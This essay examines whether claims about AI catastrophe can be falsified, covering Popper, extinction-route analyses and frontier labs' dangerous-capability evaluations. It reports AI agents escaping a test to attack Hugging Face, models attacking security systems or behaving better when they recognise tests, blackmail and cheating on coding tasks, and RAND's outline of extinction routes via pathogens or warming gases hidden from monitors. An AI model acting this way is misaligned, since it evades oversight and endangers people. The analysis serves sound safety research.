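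By contrast, a single event can refute the claim that something cannot or will never happen. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American officer of the Second World War, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. One test in New Mexico proved him wrong. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, but Nielsen thinks the bomb would have seemed obviously impossible to anyone who had not learned the new physics behind it.

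The philosopher Karl Popper described the same asymmetry in section 15 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. A strictly universal statement, such as "All ravens are black", and a strictly existential statement, such as "There are white ravens", both apply to every place and time. One white raven refutes the first and verifies the second. No number of black ravens can verify the first or refute the second, since a white raven may live where nobody has looked. Popper counted a statement as empirical science only if some observation could conflict with it, so he placed isolated existential statements outside science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he rejected verifiability as the test partly because "unicorns exist" would pass it.

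"Possibly p" means that p is true in at least one possible world, and it is even harder to refute than the claim that unicorns exist. A search of the whole universe, from beginning to end, would show whether unicorns ever exist, but not whether they could have existed.

Popper argued that strictly existential statements, meaning those not limited to a particular place or time, cannot be refuted. "There is a unicorn in this stable" is limited to one place, so anyone can refute it by looking there. A deadline likewise makes a prediction refutable. Events can never refute "AI will black out a continent", but they will refute "AI will black out a continent before 2040" if no such blackout happens by then. Adding the same deadline to "AI could black out a continent" does not make it refutable, because the absence of a blackout before 2040 would not show that one was impossible.

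Popper did not think people had to take unfalsifiable statements seriously. He imagined a claim that some Latin verse, recited in the right way, makes the devil appear. However many recitals fail, the right verse may still be untried. Popper refused to widen his criterion to count such claims as empirical, and he saw an advantage in refusing, since people could then reject them on grounds other than observation. Someone may similarly dismiss a bare "could" about AI because it explains nothing or because no known mechanism would produce the event, but she cannot claim that experience has refuted it.

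### "Will", "10 per cent likely" and "could"

The table shows what the two outcomes would mean for four claims that people might make in 2026 about a blackout before 2040.

| Claim | The blackout happens | The blackout does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| "It will happen" | True | False |
| "It is at least 10 per cent likely" | Gains support | Loses a little support |
| "It could happen" | Proved | Not refuted |
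| "It cannot happen" | Refuted | Not proved |

In the second row, one forecaster gives the blackout a 10 per cent chance and a rival gives it 1 per cent, so they give its absence 90 and 99 per cent. If there is no blackout, the evidence favours the rival by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. If there is one, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 10 to 1. This is much stronger evidence but still not proof, since events with a probability of 1 per cent do sometimes happen.

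Events also cannot refute some fairly large probabilities. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 33 per cent and points out that he therefore expects humanity to survive in most futures. Survival would not show that he had been wrong. It would favour a rival estimate of 1 per cent over his by a ratio of only about 1.5 to 1.

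A single outcome rarely refutes a probability estimate, but a long series of forecasts can usually be tested. If someone gives a 10 per cent chance to each of 44 unrelated events and none happens, her estimates were probably too high, because if they were right, the chance of that result would be below 1 per cent. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of AI doom with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could check his figure. Human extinction has no such records, because it can happen only once and would leave nobody to score the forecasts.

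A forecaster can make her claim testable by giving a rate. If she says that a continental blackout has a 10 per cent chance in any given year, the chance of twenty years in a row without one is about 12 per cent, and such a run would count seriously against her estimate. She can also forecast the steps that would lead to a blackout. A bare "could" doesn't allow this calculation, because the speaker hasn't said how likely a year without a blackout would be if she were right.

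A warning can also prevent the event it warns of. Nielsen mentions, in discussing extinction by AI, that a strong enough argument for the danger will lead people to avert it. If grid operators read the warning about the blackout and disconnect their control systems from the internet, the warning may be the reason there is no blackout in 2040. This is a fair defence of the warning only if people took precautions that would have worked.

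### Refuting a possibility claim by other means

A contradiction, a law of nature or new knowledge can still refute a possibility claim, depending on the kind of possibility the speaker meant.

Physicists appealed to the laws of nature in this way during the Second World War. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, who was helping to plan the American atomic bomb, asked whether its heat could set the atmosphere on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb made the surrounding air hot enough for fusion, and the fusion heated the next layer enough to continue, the reaction might spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon concluded that it would not. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed a fuller calculation in 1946, after the first bombs had exploded, in the Los Alamos report LA-602.

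Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusion adds to hot air with the energy that fast-moving electrons radiate away. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen nuclei react much more readily than anyone had reason to believe, and still found that the loss was larger at every temperature. At the narrowest margin, the loss was only about 1.6 times the gain, but this was at temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could produce. A further process that drains energy from electrons would widen the margin.

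When the first test left the atmosphere intact in July 1945, it refuted the claim that every atomic bomb *will* ignite the air, but not the claim that an atomic bomb *could*, because a larger one might have done so. The two thousand or so tests since then have not refuted the second claim either, for the same reason. The calculation could refute it, because an energy balance that holds at every temperature also covers bombs that nobody has built. Even so, the three physicists ended their report by calling the argument complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory, and they recommended further work.

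An apparent counterexample is the argument that the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth by creating black holes, which uses events to refute a possibility. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider can produce. In 2008 the collider's safety assessment group estimated that these collisions had already amounted to about 100,000 of the collider's complete experimental programmes, without destroying the Earth.

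The argument from the Earth's survival also needs the premise that if such collisions could destroy a planet, at least one of so many almost certainly would have. This premise ties the possibility to a frequency, so that events can refute it. Critics attacked this premise. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through the Earth at nearly the speed of light, but one made by two beams meeting head-on might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it, and then it would have time to grow.

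Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered in 2008 by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars. These are so dense that they would stop even some of the fast black holes, and astronomers observe many that are very old. If dangerous black holes could form in this way, those stars should have disappeared. Using stars also avoids another difficulty, which is that nobody could have observed the destruction of our own planet, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. (Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint about the collider in 2010.)

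Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a more general doubt in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). An argument that a disaster is extremely improbable may itself contain a mistake in its theory, its model or its calculations. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

Suppose, for illustration, that a safety argument, if sound, puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that one such argument in a thousand is flawed, and that disaster has a one in a thousand chance when the argument is flawed. The probability that the argument is flawed and disaster follows is then one in a million, about a thousand times the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, so nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the experts have made a mistake. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb,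 tested in 1954, made such a mistake. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

The formula implies that a disaster should usually be given some probability even when physics is said to rule it out. This does not make the disaster likely. If LA-602 had contained an error, the air would probably still not have burned, just as a bad proof may have a true conclusion. Likewise, a purported proof that advanced AI must be fatal should usually leave some probability that it is not.

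### Why scenarios about AI rarely allow such a proof

Both of these safety arguments concern a single physical process, and the physicists could bound it with one calculation, whatever the details of the bomb or the collision. There is no similar calculation for AI and society. An AI catastrophe might come about by many different routes, some of which depend on machines that nobody has designed and on how governments and companies would react. If r₁, r₂ and so on are all the routes by which p could happen, then

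◇p ↔ ◇r₁ ∨ ◇r₂ ∨ ◇r₃ ∨ …

A catastrophe is possible if even one route to it is open, so proving it impossible requires ruling out every route. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar argument about policy, that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, but one has to examine the alternatives before drawing conclusions about the overall risk. The paper is just as strict about warnings, since evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the rest.

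A team at RAND, an American research organisation, examined three routes to extinction one at a time for its 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. According to the lead researcher, Michael Vermeer, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team tested the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A single good counterexample would refute that hypothesis. The team assumed that an AI system was trying to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed.

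The first was nuclear war. The nine nuclear-armed countries have more than 12,000 warheads, and the team concluded that firing all of them would most likely leave survivors. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

The team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people alive today would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality of nearly 100 per cent, and that AI could spread it rapidly around the world. The main obstacle would be isolated communities, which the AI system would have to infect or kill in some other way.

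The third route was geoengineering, here meaning deliberately heating the planet. Accelerating ordinary climate change would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team estimated that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave humans with nowhere to live. The AI system would have to arrange this without international monitors stopping it.

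Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about, "though not completely out of the realm of possibility". For the gases, this is well supported as a claim about physical possibility but much less secure as a claim about practical possibility, because the team did not show how a machine could take over chemical plants and keep the production secret. The nuclear finding is the closest to LA-602, since it compares what the weapons can do with what extinction would take. But it is a judgement about what is most likely, and it covers only one route to extinction.

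The team also identified four things that an AI system would need to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep going without humans. Vermeer writes that the project would fail if any of these were missing. If he is right, this result is stronger than the analysis of the three routes, because it would apply to every route. But the requirement of an aim is doubtful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else, and a machine that filled the air with heat-trapping gases for some industrial purpose could cause extinction without aiming to.

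The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on such dangers, objected that the team had given no reason why a future AI system should limit itself to three methods. It also argued that killing everyone directly is an unnecessarily difficult way to begin. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI system might likewise take control by killing relatively few people, or by persuading and paying people, and then have as long as it liked to kill everyone else.

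The first objection is sound, because the failure of three methods cannot show that extinction would be hard by every method. The second objection describes another route but does not show that an AI system could take it. The Dutch surrendered to an army that already existed and was winning, whereas the Observatory would have to show how an AI system could gain comparable power. The Observatory concedes that calculation would do little to prove or disprove such a scenario. This is a problem for the Observatory as well as for RAND, because the Observatory also says that AI may well cause human extinction.

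Some pessimists also want an impossibility proof, in their case that superintelligence can't be controlled permanently. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the premises of arguments made by guests on a popular interview podcast. One guest, Roman Yampolskiy, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The researchers' software supplied an unstated premise for his argument, that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely. Perpetual motion is impossible because it conflicts with the laws of thermodynamics, but no comparable law is known for software. And a history of buggy programs can't refute "AI could be controlled" any more than a history without AI disasters can refute "AI could kill us".

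### An event that proved a smaller claim

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been running the agents in a test that they were meant to stay inside. The break-in showed that AI agents can leave a test and attack another company's real systems, so anyone who had said they could not was wrong.

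The intrusion did not prove that AI could cause human extinction. In the pathway that Sienicki and Sienicki sketch, a hazard has real effects, the effects spread on a large scale, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails. The intrusion matched the first steps and ended well before the later ones. It also showed that people can contain an attack of this sort, because they did. Whether they could contain one by a much more capable system remains open.

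An event can support a claim without proving it. After July 2026, someone who expected agents to exceed their limits has a better record than someone who expected agents to stay within those limits, so it is reasonable to give more weight to the first person's other forecasts about how agents behave. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports, without contradiction, both that recent cases resemble the rogue agents some people fear and that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control.

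### The complaint that the warnings are unfalsifiable

Critics of AI warnings often use Popper's vocabulary. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023), whose firm funds AI companies, calls the belief in catastrophic risk non-scientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how we would know that we were getting into a danger zone. He says the usual answer is "You can't prove it won't happen!"

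Andreessen is right about people who answer this way. They have made a bare possibility claim, which no observation could count against and which doesn't indicate how large the danger is. But his question about the danger zone has an answer when a warning includes a mechanism. Axios lists what AI would have to become much better at before it could cause a loss of control: planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. Researchers can test for each of these. If AI systems became far more capable in other respects but made no progress on any of them, the warning would look less plausible.

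Andreessen considers it a category error to think that AI will decide to kill humanity, since AI is not alive and does not want anything. If he is right, such a decision is conceptually impossible, and the claim that it "could" happen is refuted without waiting for events. However, this would refute only scenarios in which a machine wants or decides something in the sense that living things do. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that harm requires neither consciousness nor hostility, because what a system does depends on its capabilities, permissions, users and safeguards. Andreessen also makes a possibility claim of his own when he writes that AI "could be" a way to make everything people care about better, and no disappointment could falsify that claim either.

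Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more careful version of the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay criticizing Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They have an obvious interest in the matter, since they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they open the essay by saying that critics accuse their work of threatening the world. They ask for a theory with evidence behind it, and agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones.

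Barnett and colleagues object in particular to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour. Millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is weak evidence about a system's motives, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office may be plotting to poison everyone, but that this is implausible without specific evidence. Likewise, they say, it is "logically possible" that today's AI systems are all hiding malicious motives.

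The analogy works against someone who argues from the bare possibility of hidden motives, but less well against someone with a reason to suspect them. We trust the colleague partly because we know a lot about people who bake for their offices, and because nobody has trained her to appear generous whatever her intentions. Developers do train AI systems to appear friendly, so we would expect friendly answers from a system with good motives and also from many systems without them. The training therefore makes a friendly answer weaker evidence that a system is safe, without being evidence that the system is malicious.

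Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by existing systems, such as blackmail in a test and cheating on coding tasks, and say that their theory of "alien drives" predicts them. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are recognisably human and so support the opposite theory. But if this evidence counts against the alien-drives theory, their essay is wrong to call that theory unfalsifiable. They make a better point about method when they argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have responded to each surprise by saying that their theory had allowed for it all along. To avoid this charge, a theorist has to say in advance which behaviour would count against the theory.

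When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied to Barnett and colleagues that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, since the relevant behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The reader also complained that when researchers do demonstrate such behaviour, people dismiss the experiment as artificial, although it was only meant to show that the behaviour is plausible. This is a good defence of the experiments, because a single instance proves that a model can behave that way. It is an incomplete defence of the larger argument, because a theory that explains why there is no direct evidence yet needs even more support for its premises from elsewhere.

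Nielsen gives two more reasons why detailed evidence is scarce. If people can describe a route to disaster today, finding it does not take superhuman intelligence, and people who think of a convincing route have good reason not to publish it. Both points are fair and explain why a true warning might lack a detailed scenario. But a false warning would lack one too, so the absence of a scenario should not persuade anybody of the danger.

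Some defenders of the warnings add that a prediction tests a theory only against rivals that predict something different. People who said decades ago that machines would one day plan and act across many fields made a prediction that could have proved wrong, and that people who thought such machines impossible would have rejected. But their predictions may not differ until very late from those of an optimist who expects the same machines but thinks they will be harmless. In that case the optimist's theory is as hard to test as theirs. According to Koçak and colleagues, the two sides on existential risk seldom disagree about present facts and differ mainly about causes and forecasts. They sampled only podcast guests, but their findings suggest that the dispute is mostly about claims with more content than a bare "could".

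The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", is the opposite of a bare possibility claim. It is universal in form, like "All ravens are black", so one superintelligence that left anyone alive would refute it. Even on their own weaker reading, survival would be strong evidence against it. If they had put the probability of everyone's death at 95 per cent and a critic had put it at 5 per cent, survival would favour the critic by 19 to 1. The claim is therefore falsifiable, but nobody should want to run the decisive test. Without that test, the evidence has to be about the claim's premises, such as whether training gives AI systems the goals their developers intended and whether those goals persist as the systems become more capable.

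## "Cannot rule out" in AI developers' safety tests

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. When a company reports that it "cannot rule out" such an ability, it means that its tests have not shown the model to be clearly below a threshold the company set in advance. This is a much narrower claim than saying that nobody can rule out human extinction, and it leads developers to add safeguards.

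### Safeguards unless the tests exclude the danger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both define thresholds of dangerous capability and require stronger safeguards for a model that reaches one. When Anthropic announced the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it explained that its policy also requires the stronger safeguards if the company has not yet determined that a model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

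Let c be the model's capability, T the threshold, and m the margin that counts as sufficiently far. A company could add safeguards only once it has shown that c ≥ T. Under Anthropic's rule it adds them unless it has shown that

c < T − m

The two rules give the same result for a model that is clearly dangerous or clearly harmless. If the tests are inconclusive, the first rule requires only ordinary protections, while Anthropic's rule requires the stronger ones. Anthropic's rule also requires the stronger protections for a model just below the threshold, even if the company knows the model is below it.

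OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and during development as well if the model reaches the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI has also applied these requirements to models that only might have reached a threshold.

### Tests for absence and tests for presence

In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model), Anthropic divides its tests into "rule-out" and "rule-in" evaluations. A rule-out evaluation is a task that any model with the dangerous capability should manage, so a model that fails it does not have the capability. A rule-in evaluation is so demanding that only a model with the capability would pass reliably. If C is the capability, E is passing the easier test and H is passing the harder one, then

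H → C → E

Failing the easier (rule-out) test shows that a model lacks the capability, and passing the harder (rule-in) test shows that it has it. A model that passes the easier test but fails the harder one may or may not have the capability. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually require trials with human participants and take much more work.

Neither implication is quite certain in practice. A model may fail an easy test because the testers prompted it badly or gave it poor tools, and it may pass a hard one because it found the answers online. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or further training might bring out more. A critic on the forum LessWrong objects, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the purpose of such tests is to find an upper bound. The objection is correct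 for any company that wants to rule something out, because a lower bound does not show that the model cannot do more.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

The relevant threshold for Claude Opus 4 was AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

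In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25 per cent on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a factor of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a factor of 5 or more would add significantly to it. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to rule out ASL-3.

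The caution was reasonable, because the groups were small. Anthropic gave each average a margin of 13 percentage points. If one group's true average was at the top of its margin and the other's was at the bottom, the factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Those are extreme combinations, but a figure of 2.53 from so few people can exclude little. The trial also did not show that the model was dangerous, because every participant made at least one critical error.

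Anthropic also set two long virology tasks, on which a score below 50 per cent would count towards ruling the threshold out and one above 80 per cent towards ruling it in. In the best of five attempts, Claude Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on the first task and 72 per cent on the second. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model tested at the same time, scored 55 and 63.5 per cent. Neither of Sonnet 4's scores was low enough to rule the threshold out, but Anthropic relied on its experts' judgement of the evidence as a whole and decided that the model was below ASL-3.

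Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the safeguards. The company applied them anyway, partly to gain practice before they became necessary, and reserved the right to remove them if further tests were reassuring. The safeguards included more than a hundred security controls against theft of the model, and software that blocks a narrow class of answers about weapons. This software uses some extra computing and wrongly blocks some requests.

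Anthropic did rule out the next level, ASL-4, where a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop such weapons. A specialist who questioned Claude Opus 4 for two days found it about as capable as its predecessor, which had been far below that threshold. On four of six computational biology tasks, every model tested scored below the rule-out line. In a related test, the models had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening. Each model met one requirement or the other, but none met both in the same design.

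Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had determined that its earlier o3 and o4-mini models did not reach High in any category, according to their system card. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the new product as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that a series of improvements may carry a model across it even if each looks minor. If a company compared each model only with the last one and always found the difference small, it could pass any threshold without noticing.

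An OpenAI staff member quoted by Fortune (2025) conceded that "we can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to do such harm, but thought releasing it without the safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on threats from weapons of mass destruction, praised the decision as an example for other developers.

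OpenAI had evidence, but it was mixed. Outside virologists found that the agent could make a harmful project easier to run by combining information from obscure publications. Other specialists found that it still gave wrong details that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. OpenAI made the same precautionary choice for its next main model, GPT-5, whose system card describes it in almost the same words.

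### A threshold that became harder to rule out

Another of Anthropic's thresholds, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. In May 2025 Anthropic ruled this out for Claude Opus 4 without much difficulty. The model scored 0.355 on a set of research tasks where any score below 0.6 would rule out the capability, and the researchers who tried it on their own work all agreed that it could not replace a junior colleague. However, an older Claude model had scored 0.440, and Anthropic suspected that this was partly because it had written the prompts with that model in mind. A low score may therefore partly reflect the test rather than the model, although both scores were well below 0.6.

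In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the same threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out" the capability was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it released Claude Opus 4.5, the company had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6. So despite its doubt, Anthropic kept to its finding that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it did not rely on that finding alone.

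Part of the difficulty is that a test can rule out a capability only while models do badly on it. In 2025 Anthropic used a programming task on which success in fewer than 20 per cent of attempts would exclude a lesser capability. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts, or 33 per cent, and Anthropic retired the task as a rule-out test. The result did not show that the model had the capability, only that the task could no longer exclude it. As models improve, the same will happen to every easy test, leaving only expensive ones.

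### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's assessment of its unreleased model Astra went from doubt to a positive finding in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

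OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began to monitor the model for risky actions whenever it acted as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards. The doubt therefore disrupted work more here than in the biology cases, where the companies had added protections and released their models.

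On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentioned preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet it.

OpenAI had rule-in evidence for the last step. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen that material in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it raised an ordinary user's rights to full control in a well-defended operating system.

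These results prove that Astra can do such things at least under test conditions. The threshold requires that it can do them to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI's experts had to generalise from the systems they tried. That inference seems fair, because Astra succeeded against such difficult targets.

Despite this finding, OpenAI began to release the model on 3 September as its first at the Critical level, because it judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The decision therefore depended on how well the safeguards work, and the evidence on that is also incomplete. In OpenAI's tests with known methods of getting round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on further layers of monitoring to catch requests that Astra did not refuse.

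### What a clean series of tests leaves open

Often the testers want to know whether a model will do something harmful, such as attacking a computer it has no permission to touch. Suppose they run it n times and it never does. If the true rate is p per run and the runs are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability is 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

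p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above this bound, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate | Events this would allow in a million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 310,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

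(The first row uses the exact formula, since 3/n is a poor approximation for so few runs.)

A model that millions of people use could pass 300 test runs without a failure and still cause thousands of incidents. But the lower bound is zero in every row, because a model that will never do the harmful thing would produce the same record. The 10,000 events are the most that the evidence allows by this standard, not the expected number.

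The eight runs in the first row correspond to a test in the ChatGPT agent system card. OpenAI manually tested the agent on eight tasks where it might share sensitive data by mistake, and the agent passed all eight. If these had been a random sample from a larger class of tasks, the result would not rule out a failure rate of up to 31 per cent in that class. OpenAI chose tasks it considered especially risky, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower, but the formula does not give the difference.

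A common way of calculating margins of error can hide this problem. For its tests of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI repeatedly drew random samples from its results and measured how much their averages varied. It warned that the margins are too narrow when a model has made few attempts and nearly always passes or nearly always fails. In the extreme case, such as eight passes out of eight, every sample contains only passes, so the method gives a failure rate of exactly zero with no margin of error.

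The bound also depends on the runs being independent. If the 300 runs are ten repetitions of 30 tasks, and the model does the same thing every time it sees a given task, the testers have only 30 independent observations and the upper bound is about 10 per cent instead of 1. The runs must also be representative of real use. Malicious users search for the rare wording that works and pass it on, rather than choosing requests at random.

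Representativeness fails most seriously if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Let r be the probability that the model recognises a test and behaves well for that reason. The harmful behaviour then shows up in a test run with probability (1 − r)p, and the upper bound on the rate in real use becomes

p ≤ 3 / ((1 − r)n)

If the model recognises nine tests out of ten, 300 clean runs count as only 30, and the bound rises to about 10 per cent. If it recognises all of them (r = 1), no number of clean runs gives a bound. Testers rarely know r, so they need other evidence, for example about how the model recognises a test. The formula is not evidence that r is high for any particular model.

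Tests and use can also differ for ordinary reasons, and in two cases testers measured something weaker than the model at its best. While the organisation SecureBio was examining ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed and began to answer after a single short step of reasoning, and on some tests it scored worse than the older o3. For one of its virology tasks, Anthropic used versions of its models without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. The finished versions later scored higher.

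After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. This is strong evidence that Astra behaves better in such situations. But the text of OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of tests, which determines how high Astra's true rate could still be. At 95 per cent confidence, no attempts in 20 tests would be consistent with a rate of up to 14 per cent, and none in 300 with a rate of up to 1 per cent. OpenAI also cautions that the figures describe behaviour under test conditions, not in normal use.

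### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps beginners in biology is to test them in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 could use only the internet, while 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters. Participants were told only the goal of each task and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

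The main question was how many people would complete the core sequence of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus (a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes). Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates practically equal. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI being either a large hindrance or a large benefit.

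Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves somewhat less weight. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit happens to match the earlier one). The interval includes both 1, meaning no effect, and 2, meaning a doubling. The trial therefore leaves open whether AI helped novices, but it does make a tripling of their chance of success unlikely.

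Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36 per cent of the time. They had expected far more people to finish. Specialists and practised forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the results surprised many experts who had expected a larger effect. But the experts' forecasts imply a 2.25-fold increase, which is also inside both intervals. The trial is strong evidence that they overestimated how many beginners would succeed, but much weaker evidence that they overestimated how much AI would help.

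Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. Participants who had it got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of them managed to grow the cells, against 55 per cent of the others. Yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Scale Labs carried out a separate study, done on computers, with SecureBio and two universities. In it, novices with AI consistently beat those with only an internet search, and did better than trained experts on several tests. Skill at written tasks evidently does not carry over fully to laboratory work, so a company that relied on written tests alone could overestimate the danger.

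The trial may overstate or understate what novices can do with AI. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so completing the sequence did not show that a novice could do it alone elsewhere. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, 40 per cent of those with access to it never gave it a picture of their work, and the models dated from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

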